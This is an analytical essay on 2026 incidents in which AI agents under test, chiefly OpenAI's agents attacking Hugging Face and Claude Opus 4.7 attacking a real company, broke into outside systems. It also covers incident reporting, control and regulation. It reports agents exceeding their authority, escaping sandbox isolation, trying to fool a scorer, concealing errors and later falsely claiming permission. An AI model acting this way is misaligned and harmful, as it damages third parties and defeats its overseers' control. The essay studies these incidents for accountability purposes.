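Control is harder to judge. OpenAI's staff began to stop the ExploitGym runs on 19 July, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the agents could prevent this or that any agent had copied its model to a machine outside OpenAI. But by then the agents had been attacking other organisations for more than a week without OpenAI's knowledge. A company that can stop an agent has little control over it in practice if it doesn't know the agent is misbehaving. OpenAI seems to accept part of this, since it called the incident a warning that current models could cause "loss-of-control incidents".

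Only the meaning to do with authority fits all the cases that began in tests, because it is broad enough to cover both an agent that misunderstood its permission and one that knew it had none. Most people who call an employee "rogue" probably mean that the employee knew they were exceeding their authority. If the word requires that knowledge, it fits the attack on Hugging Face well and probably fits AISI's incident, but it poorly describes Opus 4.7, which mostly obeyed the prohibitions it saw.

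### What journalists and companies wrote

When OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July, it called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident" and did not use the word "rogue". The next day, in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, Fatimah (2026) reported for the German broadcaster DW that OpenAI had said its models "went rogue". NPR published *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* a day later. Readers of either headline could easily have thought that the word was OpenAI's. Axios had already managed without it in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

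By the autumn the label covered much more than break-ins:

- In September Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, applied it to the cases OpenAI had published as examples of misalignment. In some of these, a model had concealed its errors.
- In October Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, applied it to cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI had classed two of them as "critical" but took months to discover and disclose them.
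- A Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) uses "unauthorized activity" and "rogue AI agent activity" in the same sentence.
- TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) concerns the same warnings, which OpenAI itself said were about "misaligned agent activity".

Some writers put "rogue" in quotation marks to distance themselves from the word. Alspach (2026) does this in the text of *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* but not in the headline.

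The organisations involved used drier words than "rogue", and OpenAI's changed over time. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue, but later concluded that the models had resorted to "misaligned strategies" to solve hard tasks. OpenAI's technical report also calls the models' actions "unintended". AISI wrote of "unsanctioned" actions, and Hugging Face said that an "autonomous" system had carried out the whole attack.

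These words have different meanings, but none of them tells the reader whether an agent recognised a limit before crossing it.

### The case against the word

One complaint is that "rogue" suggests a mind in revolt. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told NPR that describing the attack as an agent acting alone makes the software seem human and deflects some criticism from OpenAI. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," he said. Higgins goes further, saying AI cannot think for itself or take independent actions.

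The agents' own reasoning gives some support to Cools. The agent that paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems took another agent's "GO" as the authorisation it needed, and a rebel wouldn't usually wait for permission. The agents were also trying to do well on a test that OpenAI had set them, which is very different from rejecting their makers.

But Cools also said that the system had followed specific instructions in its prompt. He said this in July, before OpenAI and the outside investigators had published their reports, and the agents' instructions turned out to limit them to one flaw in one target. Higgins's claim is also too strong. Whether or not an AI system can think, no person chose Hugging Face as a target. OpenAI says that agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed", and the other evidence about the attack supports this.

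Another complaint is that the word draws attention away from the people who set up the test. A reader who learns only that an agent "went rogue" won't ask why its sandbox had a path to the internet, or why staff let the run continue after an alert. Dubach argues that 17,600 actions "do not make a rogue AI", and that readers should distinguish what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted. This is good advice, because the number of actions mainly reflects how long the agents ran and how many there were.

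The most important accusation is that companies use the word to escape blame. Bernard Montel, a technology chief at the security company Tenable, makes it in an interview by Collins (2026), *‘Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame’*. Higgins makes a version of this accusation against the journalists and other commentators who use the word.

This is partly wrong as a description of OpenAI's own language, since neither its July statement nor its August blog post contains the word "rogue". Higgins's best example doesn't contain it either. In September OpenAI said that in 53 cases AI agents in its research environment had sent data, including images that users had uploaded, to outside services "when they shouldn't have". Higgins objects that this wording puts the responsibility on the agents. He has a point, because OpenAI could have written that it had failed to stop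 its agents from sending the data. But the problem is that the sentence leaves out this failure, and replacing "rogue" with "misaligned" across the press would not fix that.

If "rogue" covers misbehaviour that companies tried to provoke, concealed errors and the attack on Hugging Face, readers also can't tell from the word whether anything serious happened. Higgins cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models took steps that outsiders might consider problematic. In some of these, the companies had been trying to make the models misbehave.

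### The case for it

Milder words can mislead too. "Unauthorized access" covers both accidents and deliberate break-ins, and what many of OpenAI's agents did was closer to a deliberate break-in. One reasoned that attacking Hugging Face with a leaked token was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, then added "Yet goal solution." Others saw the same message board and refused to join in, including one that called the break-in "clearly unethical". When some agents carry on despite recognising a limit that led others to stop, a word that implies wrongdoing is more accurate than "unintended".

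The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's technical report treats the problem as mostly prosaic and quotes almost none of the models' reasoning. OpenAI's blog post from the same day does quote that reasoning, including the passages above, but someone who read only the technical report would get a tamer picture of the agents' behaviour.

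Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told NPR that, as far as anyone could tell, the agent "did this hack all by itself", and that he had not seen a language model show more autonomy in a cyber operation. He compared the test to telling a student to be as bad as possible, locking the student in a room and leaving for the weekend. If the student breaks out and robs the teacher's house, he said, whoever set up the exercise also looks foolish. Observers can therefore stress an agent's independence without excusing its developer.

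People already call some bank traders "rogue" while still holding the bank responsible. In 2012 a London court jailed Kweku Adoboli, a trader whose unauthorised deals had cost UBS about $2.3 billion. Newspapers called him a rogue trader, but Britain's financial regulator still fined UBS £29.7 million for its weak controls. The comparison isn't perfect, since Adoboli could go to prison and an AI agent can't, so if people blamed an agent instead of its developer, nobody would face a penalty for the harm.

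Companies have also used the word as an excuse. For years the publisher of the *News of the World*, a British newspaper, blamed phone hacking on a single "rogue reporter". The excuse worked until evidence emerged that the practice was widespread.

"Rogue" seems fair for the attack on Hugging Face if the writer also names OpenAI and explains that the agents exceeded their authority. It would be misleading for Opus 4.7, and far too strong for the agents that copied public data from the SEC. In every case, describing what the agent did and had reason to know would be more useful than the label.

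### Who has taken the blame

The word "rogue" may not protect companies from regulators. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law, and seeks financial penalties and a court order to make OpenAI change its practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), the BBC reported that this appeared to be the first such suit by an American state over the incident.

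The complaint rejects the word, saying that press coverage and OpenAI's own statements had evoked "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI when the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It calls the break-in "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face", which has the opposite fault because it could suggest that someone at OpenAI ordered the attack. LAist still used the word, in quotation marks, in its headline *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

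California dislikes the word, but its case depends on much of what people mean by it. California says in its complaint that OpenAI knew its models were unpredictable and could often take deceptive and destructive actions to finish a task. The complaint also refers repeatedly to "loss of control", which is one of the meanings of "rogue". The two positions are consistent. A man is more to blame for leaving the gate open if he knows that his dog bites. Similarly, if OpenAI knew that its agents were likely to exceed their authority, their misbehaviour strengthens the case against the company.

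No court has yet tested these allegations. The complaint says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but its opening pages don't explain what counted as a loss of control. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That defence spreads responsibility across the industry rather than placing it on the agents.

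The European Commission has also questioned companies. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relayed a Euronews report in October that the EU's AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the Commission says it has only requested information and is still assessing the replies. It asked for more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU.

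Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales. But the Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during tests, so some legal experts doubt that the Act applies. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the companies avoid a penalty in Europe, the research exemption is a much more likely reason than the use of the word "rogue".

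A company may protect itself better by withholding evidence than by choosing its words carefully. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports California's claim that OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with a little public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is true, the case resembles that of the *News of the World*, where the "rogue reporter" story lasted only as long as outsiders lacked the evidence to challenge it.

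None of this proves that the word is harmless. Lawyers and regulators can demand documents, but most people see only headlines, and nobody knows whether the authorities would have acted sooner if the headlines had been different. Still, writers can use the word and also blame people. For example, Lowery (2026), in *Rogue AI agents aren’t flukes, they’re patterns*, treats the breaches as a sign of a gap in governance.

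Neither Cools nor Higgins offers evidence that the word "rogue" changes whom readers blame. In a related 2020 study by Ziv Epstein and colleagues about a portrait made with AI, describing the AI as an agent instead of a tool changed how humanlike it seemed to people, which affected how they divided the credit. But credit for a picture is different from blame for a break-in, and the study varied the whole description, not one word. Researchers could easily test the word's effect directly by giving people the same account of the Hugging Face attack with "rogue", "misaligned" or "unauthorized" in the headline, and asking how much of the blame belongs to OpenAI.

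## How an incident report should describe an agent's behaviour

An organisation that an AI agent has broken into needs to know which passwords to change. Other developers need to know whether their own test networks have the same gap, and researchers need to know whether the model would break in again. In 2026 developers mostly decided for themselves what to tell each group and when. OpenAI publicly took responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in within about a day of making the connection, but it took about four weeks to tell the Australian government about the Medicare site.

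### The ten practices of NIST, NSA and CISA

In October 2026 three American agencies, NIST (standards), CISA (cybersecurity) and the NSA (intelligence and the protection of government networks), published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a list of voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced agents. The document uses "super intelligence" where most people would write "advanced AI", and its definition of an agent sets no minimum level of ability. Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) describes it as the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing test sandboxes.

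| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls. 2. Get staff and the organisation ready to respond. |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Check and secure the monitors themselves. |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Limit the activity and shut it down. |
| Recover | 7. Check and strengthen containment before restarting the agents. |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information publicly. |

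The agencies want to prevent what they call control incidents, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits, even unwritten ones. An incident can happen in training, testing or ordinary use, and it need not harm any outsider. The attack on Hugging Face clearly qualifies, but the 2025 espionage campaign doesn't, because people directed it. An agent that follows malicious instructions hidden in an email doesn't qualify either.

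Some agents joined the attack on Hugging Face because another agent assigned them work, and these are harder to classify. The agencies treat an action as instructed if the operator or "any adversarial source" instructed it, but they don't say whether another misbehaving agent is such a source. The attack as a whole still counts as uninstructed, since nobody instructed the agents that started it.

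A developer using this definition would have had to consider the German wiki, which OpenAI had kept quiet about because it didn't see the posts as a security incident. Unauthorised contact with outsiders can be a control incident even if the agent doesn't break into anything. The agencies point out that a cybersecurity incident targets a computer system, while a control incident comes from an AI system, so one event can be both.

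The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have led to a control incident but didn't. An example would be a run where Claude mistakenly had internet access but solved its exercise without using it. If someone had noticed and reported one such run early in 2026, Anthropic could have closed the network before the later break-ins.

Much of the technical advice matches what went wrong in 2026. Developers should:

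- give an agent only the access that its task requires;
- send any network traffic through a monitored gateway, preferably to a short list of approved addresses;
- use fresh infrastructure for each run where possible, and block unintended communication between agents;
- state the scope, restrictions and rules of engagement in the instructions;
- be able to stop agents quickly;
- expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the set-up.

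OpenAI's shared package server went against several of these recommendations. The agencies also recommend drills and a channel for outsiders to report problems. Such a channel costs very little and might have helped the researchers who found the wiki posts.

Severity is a weak point because the agencies tell companies to score how serious each incident is but leave a common scoring system to future work. Until there is one, a company can keep an incident off its public list by scoring it as minor.

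Parnes (2026) complains in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. Practice 8 covers affected parties, but the agencies wrote the document for the organisations that run the agents, and because it is voluntary, victims can't require anyone to follow it. Hugging Face had to investigate for itself and learned who had attacked it only after cutting the agents off.

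### METR's proposal for investigations

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI took responsibility for the attack, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. A propensity is what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers leading the investigations or at least reviewing them closely.

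METR's questions about the behaviour itself include which models took part, which safeguards were on and how the agents' reasoning changed over time. Investigators should also find out whether the agents deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They should ask whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove its cause.

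A company can't answer these questions just by describing what the agent did. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a bad action alone doesn't establish misalignment, because the model may have had a benign reason. It adds that researchers who looked closely at worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. Anthropic, by contrast, blamed its models more after studying its incidents. The first explanation was unreliable in both cases, so an early report should describe the actions firmly and the motives tentatively.

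METR asks that investigators be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts or rebuild the test environments, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. In the most thorough version, researchers would remove part of the training data and train the model again to see whether the behaviour disappears. This would give the best evidence about causes, but it could be very expensive for a large model. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

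The investigation at OpenAI was the narrower kind. Wijk and colleagues read transcripts and spoke to nine researchers in some depth, but they couldn't run the main model, and their agreement didn't cover how it was trained. So they could answer many of METR's questions about the behaviour but few about its cause.

### Who controls an outside investigation

Some readers on the forum LessWrong thought that OpenAI's control over access and publication made the investigation less than independent. One commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", arguing that OpenAI could redact what it disliked and refuse to invite the investigators back. Another reader objected to the narrow scope, but someone else pointed out that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice when the first data proved inadequate.

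The critic wanted companies to give investigators the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States. An aircraft manufacturer can help the board with technical questions, but the board writes the report and doesn't need the manufacturer's permission to publish it.

Wijk and colleagues had already answered part of this objection in their report. They explain that METR depends on good working relationships with companies and that they didn't want to discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. In effect, they argue that limited access is better than none, which is true as long as access is voluntary.

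"In any sense" is too strong. The investigators disagreed with OpenAI's first explanation of what the agents wanted, and they published a long list of their own limitations. But beyond the redactions, they also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. Readers can't judge how much this mattered without seeing the earlier draft. A list of the changes the company asked for would help and wouldn't have to reveal any secrets.

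A right to block publication of a review is worse than a right to redact it, because the public might never learn that a blocked review existed, and the published reviews could be the more favourable ones. Anthropic had the right to block Jurkovic and colleagues' review of its August risk report. The reviewers say they changed only minor wording and some methodology after Anthropic's feedback. METR expects different terms in future.

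Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) proposes giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, because they arose much earlier in development. This seems right, since OpenAI's agents were already exchanging unauthorised messages during training in May. Apollo is trying to become an embedded evaluator, so it would benefit if companies adopted the idea. Access also doesn't guarantee the right to publish, and an evaluator with full access who needs permission to publish may be less useful to the public than one with less access who doesn't.

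Developers do have good reason to be careful about what material leaves their premises. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. An investigator's copy of the Hugging Face transcripts would be valuable to a criminal. Investigators can avoid much of this risk by working on the developer's premises, as they did at OpenAI, without giving the developer control over their conclusions.

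### What the law requires

Laws in California, New York and the European Union require AI developers to report some incidents. All three focus on severe harm, so they fit the intrusions of 2026 poorly.

| Law | What a developer must report | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents", mainly deaths or injuries, catastrophic harm, and some deception of the developer | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
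| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, in terms close to California's | A state office that oversees AI developers | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | "Serious incidents", such as deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |

For the EU, a voluntary code of practice adds more exact deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

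SB 53 probably leaves out most of these intrusions, though it doesn't exclude internal testing. Nobody was killed or injured in the attack on Hugging Face, so California would have to rely on the category for deception. This applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law's threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's agents got past its network controls and tried to fool a scorer, but lawyers could argue about whether this deceived OpenAI and whether it made a catastrophe more likely. The law exempts tests designed to provoke such deception, but that exemption probably wouldn't cover ExploitGym, which tests hacking.

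Claude Opus 4.7's intrusion would be even less likely to qualify. The model used a network path that people had left open, and nothing suggests that it deceived Anthropic. A developer's model could therefore break into a real company and delete records without the developer having to report it to California.

The EU's definition has a similar gap, and its exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market adds another. It is easier to argue that the exemption covers OpenAI's unreleased prototype than that it covers GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale when about 5 percent of the attacking agents ran on it.

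Shorter deadlines would have helped in only some cases. OpenAI took four weeks to tell Australia, which would have breached a 72-hour or 15-day limit if one had applied. But deadlines usually run from when a developer learns of an incident, and OpenAI took nine days after the first command on Hugging Face's servers to realise that its own agents were responsible, a delay that only better monitoring could have shortened.

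Under these laws, the report also goes to a regulator, not to the organisation the agent broke into, so Parnes's complaint about neglected victims applies more strongly to the laws than to the agencies' guidance. Data protection laws may require someone to tell the people whose data leaked, but that duty often falls on the organisation that held the data, which may itself be the victim.

Officials can still demand information when no reporting law applies. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in late August while investigating the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A subpoena can force a company to hand over documents it would never publish, but it comes late, and the answers may stay confidential.

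### What a good report contains

A report should make clear what the agent did, what it had permission to do, and how sure anyone is about why it acted. The ten items below would cover this for most incidents.

| Item | Why to include it |
|---|---|
| **Instructions**, word for word where possible | A reader can see whether the agent ignored a limit, never received one, or had false information. |
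| **Authorisation**, including who could have permitted the action | Silence in a prompt isn't permission, and a developer can't give permission on a stranger's behalf. |
| **Model and safeguards** | Customers can tell whether they use the same model and whether their version has a filter that this one lacked. |
| **Environment**, including what the agent could reach by mistake | Other developers can look for the same gap. |
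| **Actions**, with dates and times, including failed attempts | Other organisations can search their own logs, and researchers can see how often the agent tried. |
| **Harm**, with separate statements about what the agent read, copied, changed and deleted | Each calls for a different repair. |
| **Detection**, including missed warnings | A reader can tell whether the monitoring worked or an outsider happened to notice. |
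| **Reasoning**, with the strength of the evidence | A model's stated reason may be incomplete or wrong. |
| **Unknowns** | "We found no stolen data" means little if nobody could check. |
| **Corrections**, with dates and the original wording | People who acted on the first version can see what has changed. |

Companies could publish some of these items within days. Eight days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, neither it nor OpenAI had published the exact date of the attack, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Hugging Face had said only that it happened "earlier this week", although the agents had first run commands on its servers the Saturday before. A company that searched its logs only from that Monday could have missed most of the attack. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told journalists that OpenAI was still investigating. That is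 a good reason to say little about motives, but a weaker reason to leave out dates.

Hugging Face handled the unknowns better. It said in its first disclosure that it didn't know which model was behind the attack or who was operating it, as the forensic software company Elcomsoft notes. OpenAI supplied both answers five days later. If Hugging Face had guessed at a culprit, it would have had to retract the guess or might have misled other investigators.

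Dubach separates facts from interpretations by labelling claims. A claim is "confirmed" if named evidence supports it, "assessed" if a named source has interpreted the evidence, "unknown" if the investigation hasn't settled it, and "corrected" if a later statement has changed it. He also describes access, modification and publication in separate sentences, because an agent that obtained permission to change a file may not have changed it. Readers told only that "the agent compromised the repository" can't tell which of these happened.

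The labels work well for actions but are too coarse for motives. A claim labelled "assessed" could rest on one sentence of an agent's reasoning or on a hundred controlled reruns, so the report should also describe the evidence. For example, the claim that OpenAI's agents mainly wanted to learn about the scorer comes from an AI model's reading of 100 transcripts. The agents' behaviour supports it, but nobody could rerun the main model to check. The claim that a clear prohibition would have kept Opus 4.7 off the real company's site deserves more confidence because it rests on reruns.

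A transcript can show that the agent wrote that the company was real. Saying that the agent "knew" this is a conclusion, and the writer should give the reason for it.

A thorough account can be too long for most of the people who need it. OpenAI's technical report is 37 pages long and the outside investigators' is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Most readers will see only a summary or a headline, so the company should write a short version that includes the uncomfortable facts, rather than leave that to journalists.

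### Rewriting a headline

"AI went rogue and hacked a company" leaves out who ran the AI, what it was supposed to do and which company it attacked. "OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test" is only three words longer and answers all three questions. An accurate opening paragraph could read:

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and copied private data. OpenAI had told each agent to attack a practice program through one particular flaw. No person told them to attack Hugging Face, which had not agreed to be attacked, and many of the agents wrote that it was outside their task. Most ran on a research prototype, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, without the filters that normally block hacking. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but they exchanged messages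 through a shared server and used flaws in it to reach the internet. OpenAI staff had seen warning signs in May and June. Outside investigators think most of the agents were trying to find out how the test's scorer worked so that they could fool it, but the evidence for this is largely the agents' written reasoning.

The paragraph describes the decisions of OpenAI's staff and the choices of the agents in separate sentences. That should suit both people Scientific American quotes on such incidents. Mitchell wants the human decisions to stay visible, while Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, stresses that agents repeatedly chose routes their operators hadn't authorised.

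In its summary, OpenAI said plainly that its models had compromised Hugging Face's systems, but it was less clear about its own part. It described the models as "operating under reduced safeguards", which leaves readers to infer that OpenAI had reduced them. Elcomsoft overstates the change by writing that OpenAI had deliberately switched off the agent's "cyber safety refusals". That could suggest that the agents had no safety training at all, when GPT-5.6 Sol had lost its filters but not its training.

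The same headline about Claude Opus 4.7 would need a different correction:

In a security exercise that the company Irregular built for Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company's systems in four runs, downloaded user data and deleted records. The instructions told the model to attack a fictional company, whose name was also the real company's web address. They set no limits on where the model could look and wrongly said that it had no internet access. In each run the model eventually wrote that the company was real, but this did not make it stop. When researchers questioned it later, it usually said that it had permission, though nobody had given it any. Anthropic discovered the break-ins when it searched its records in July 2026. It first blamed mainly the test's set-up, and later also blamed the model.

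Both paragraphs use "broke into", because that is what happened whatever the agent believed. The main difference is in the instructions. OpenAI's agents were given a limit and went past it, so the paragraph about them gives the limit before describing their reasoning. Opus 4.7 was given a false description of its situation and no stated limit. Readers would judge it too harshly without knowing this, but the paragraph also has to include the fact that the model recognised a real company and carried on.

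"Later said that it had permission" is deliberately weaker than "believed that it had permission". The model gave that answer when researchers questioned it after the run, and it might not have considered permission during the run itself.

### What to leave out

A report that describes an attack in too much detail can help someone repeat it. Developers should withhold passwords and keys that still work, attack code for unpatched flaws, and detailed methods of hiding from monitors or falsifying records. Other developers can protect themselves if they know that agents used a shared package server to exchange messages and reach the internet, even if the report leaves out the commands.

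Once a software maker has released a patch and users have had a chance to install it, naming the product and the affected versions helps more people than it harms. Describing methods that were already common knowledge also reveals little. Anthropic even released the transcript of Mythos 5's run.

A developer can also write more than one version of a report. Security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol to label how widely recipients may share something. NIST, NSA and CISA marked their document "TLP:CLEAR", which lets anyone share it, while a red label restricts sharing to particular people. A victim could receive the full list of stolen credentials under a restrictive label, other developers could receive technical indicators, and the public could read an account that leaves out both. Victims should have a say in whether the public version names them.

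A report should state why it withholds something, and distinguish commercial secrecy from security. OpenAI limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to protect its intellectual property, not to prevent attacks. For the same reason, it removed some context about how it had trained and used the prototype, and part of a name one agent had chosen for itself. The missing information about training matters most, because it could help explain why the agents behaved as they did. OpenAI could give it to a regulator or an outside investigator in confidence.

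Future models may also learn from these reports, since developers train them on text from the internet. One reader on LessWrong wanted the investigators to name the agent that refused to join the attack, so that later models would have a good example to follow. Another suggested training models on versions of the report with and without the name and comparing their behaviour. A single name probably has little effect, but a similar experiment could answer the more important question of whether reading detailed accounts of successful cheating makes a model more likely to cheat. If it does, developers could keep those accounts out of their training data and still publish them for people.
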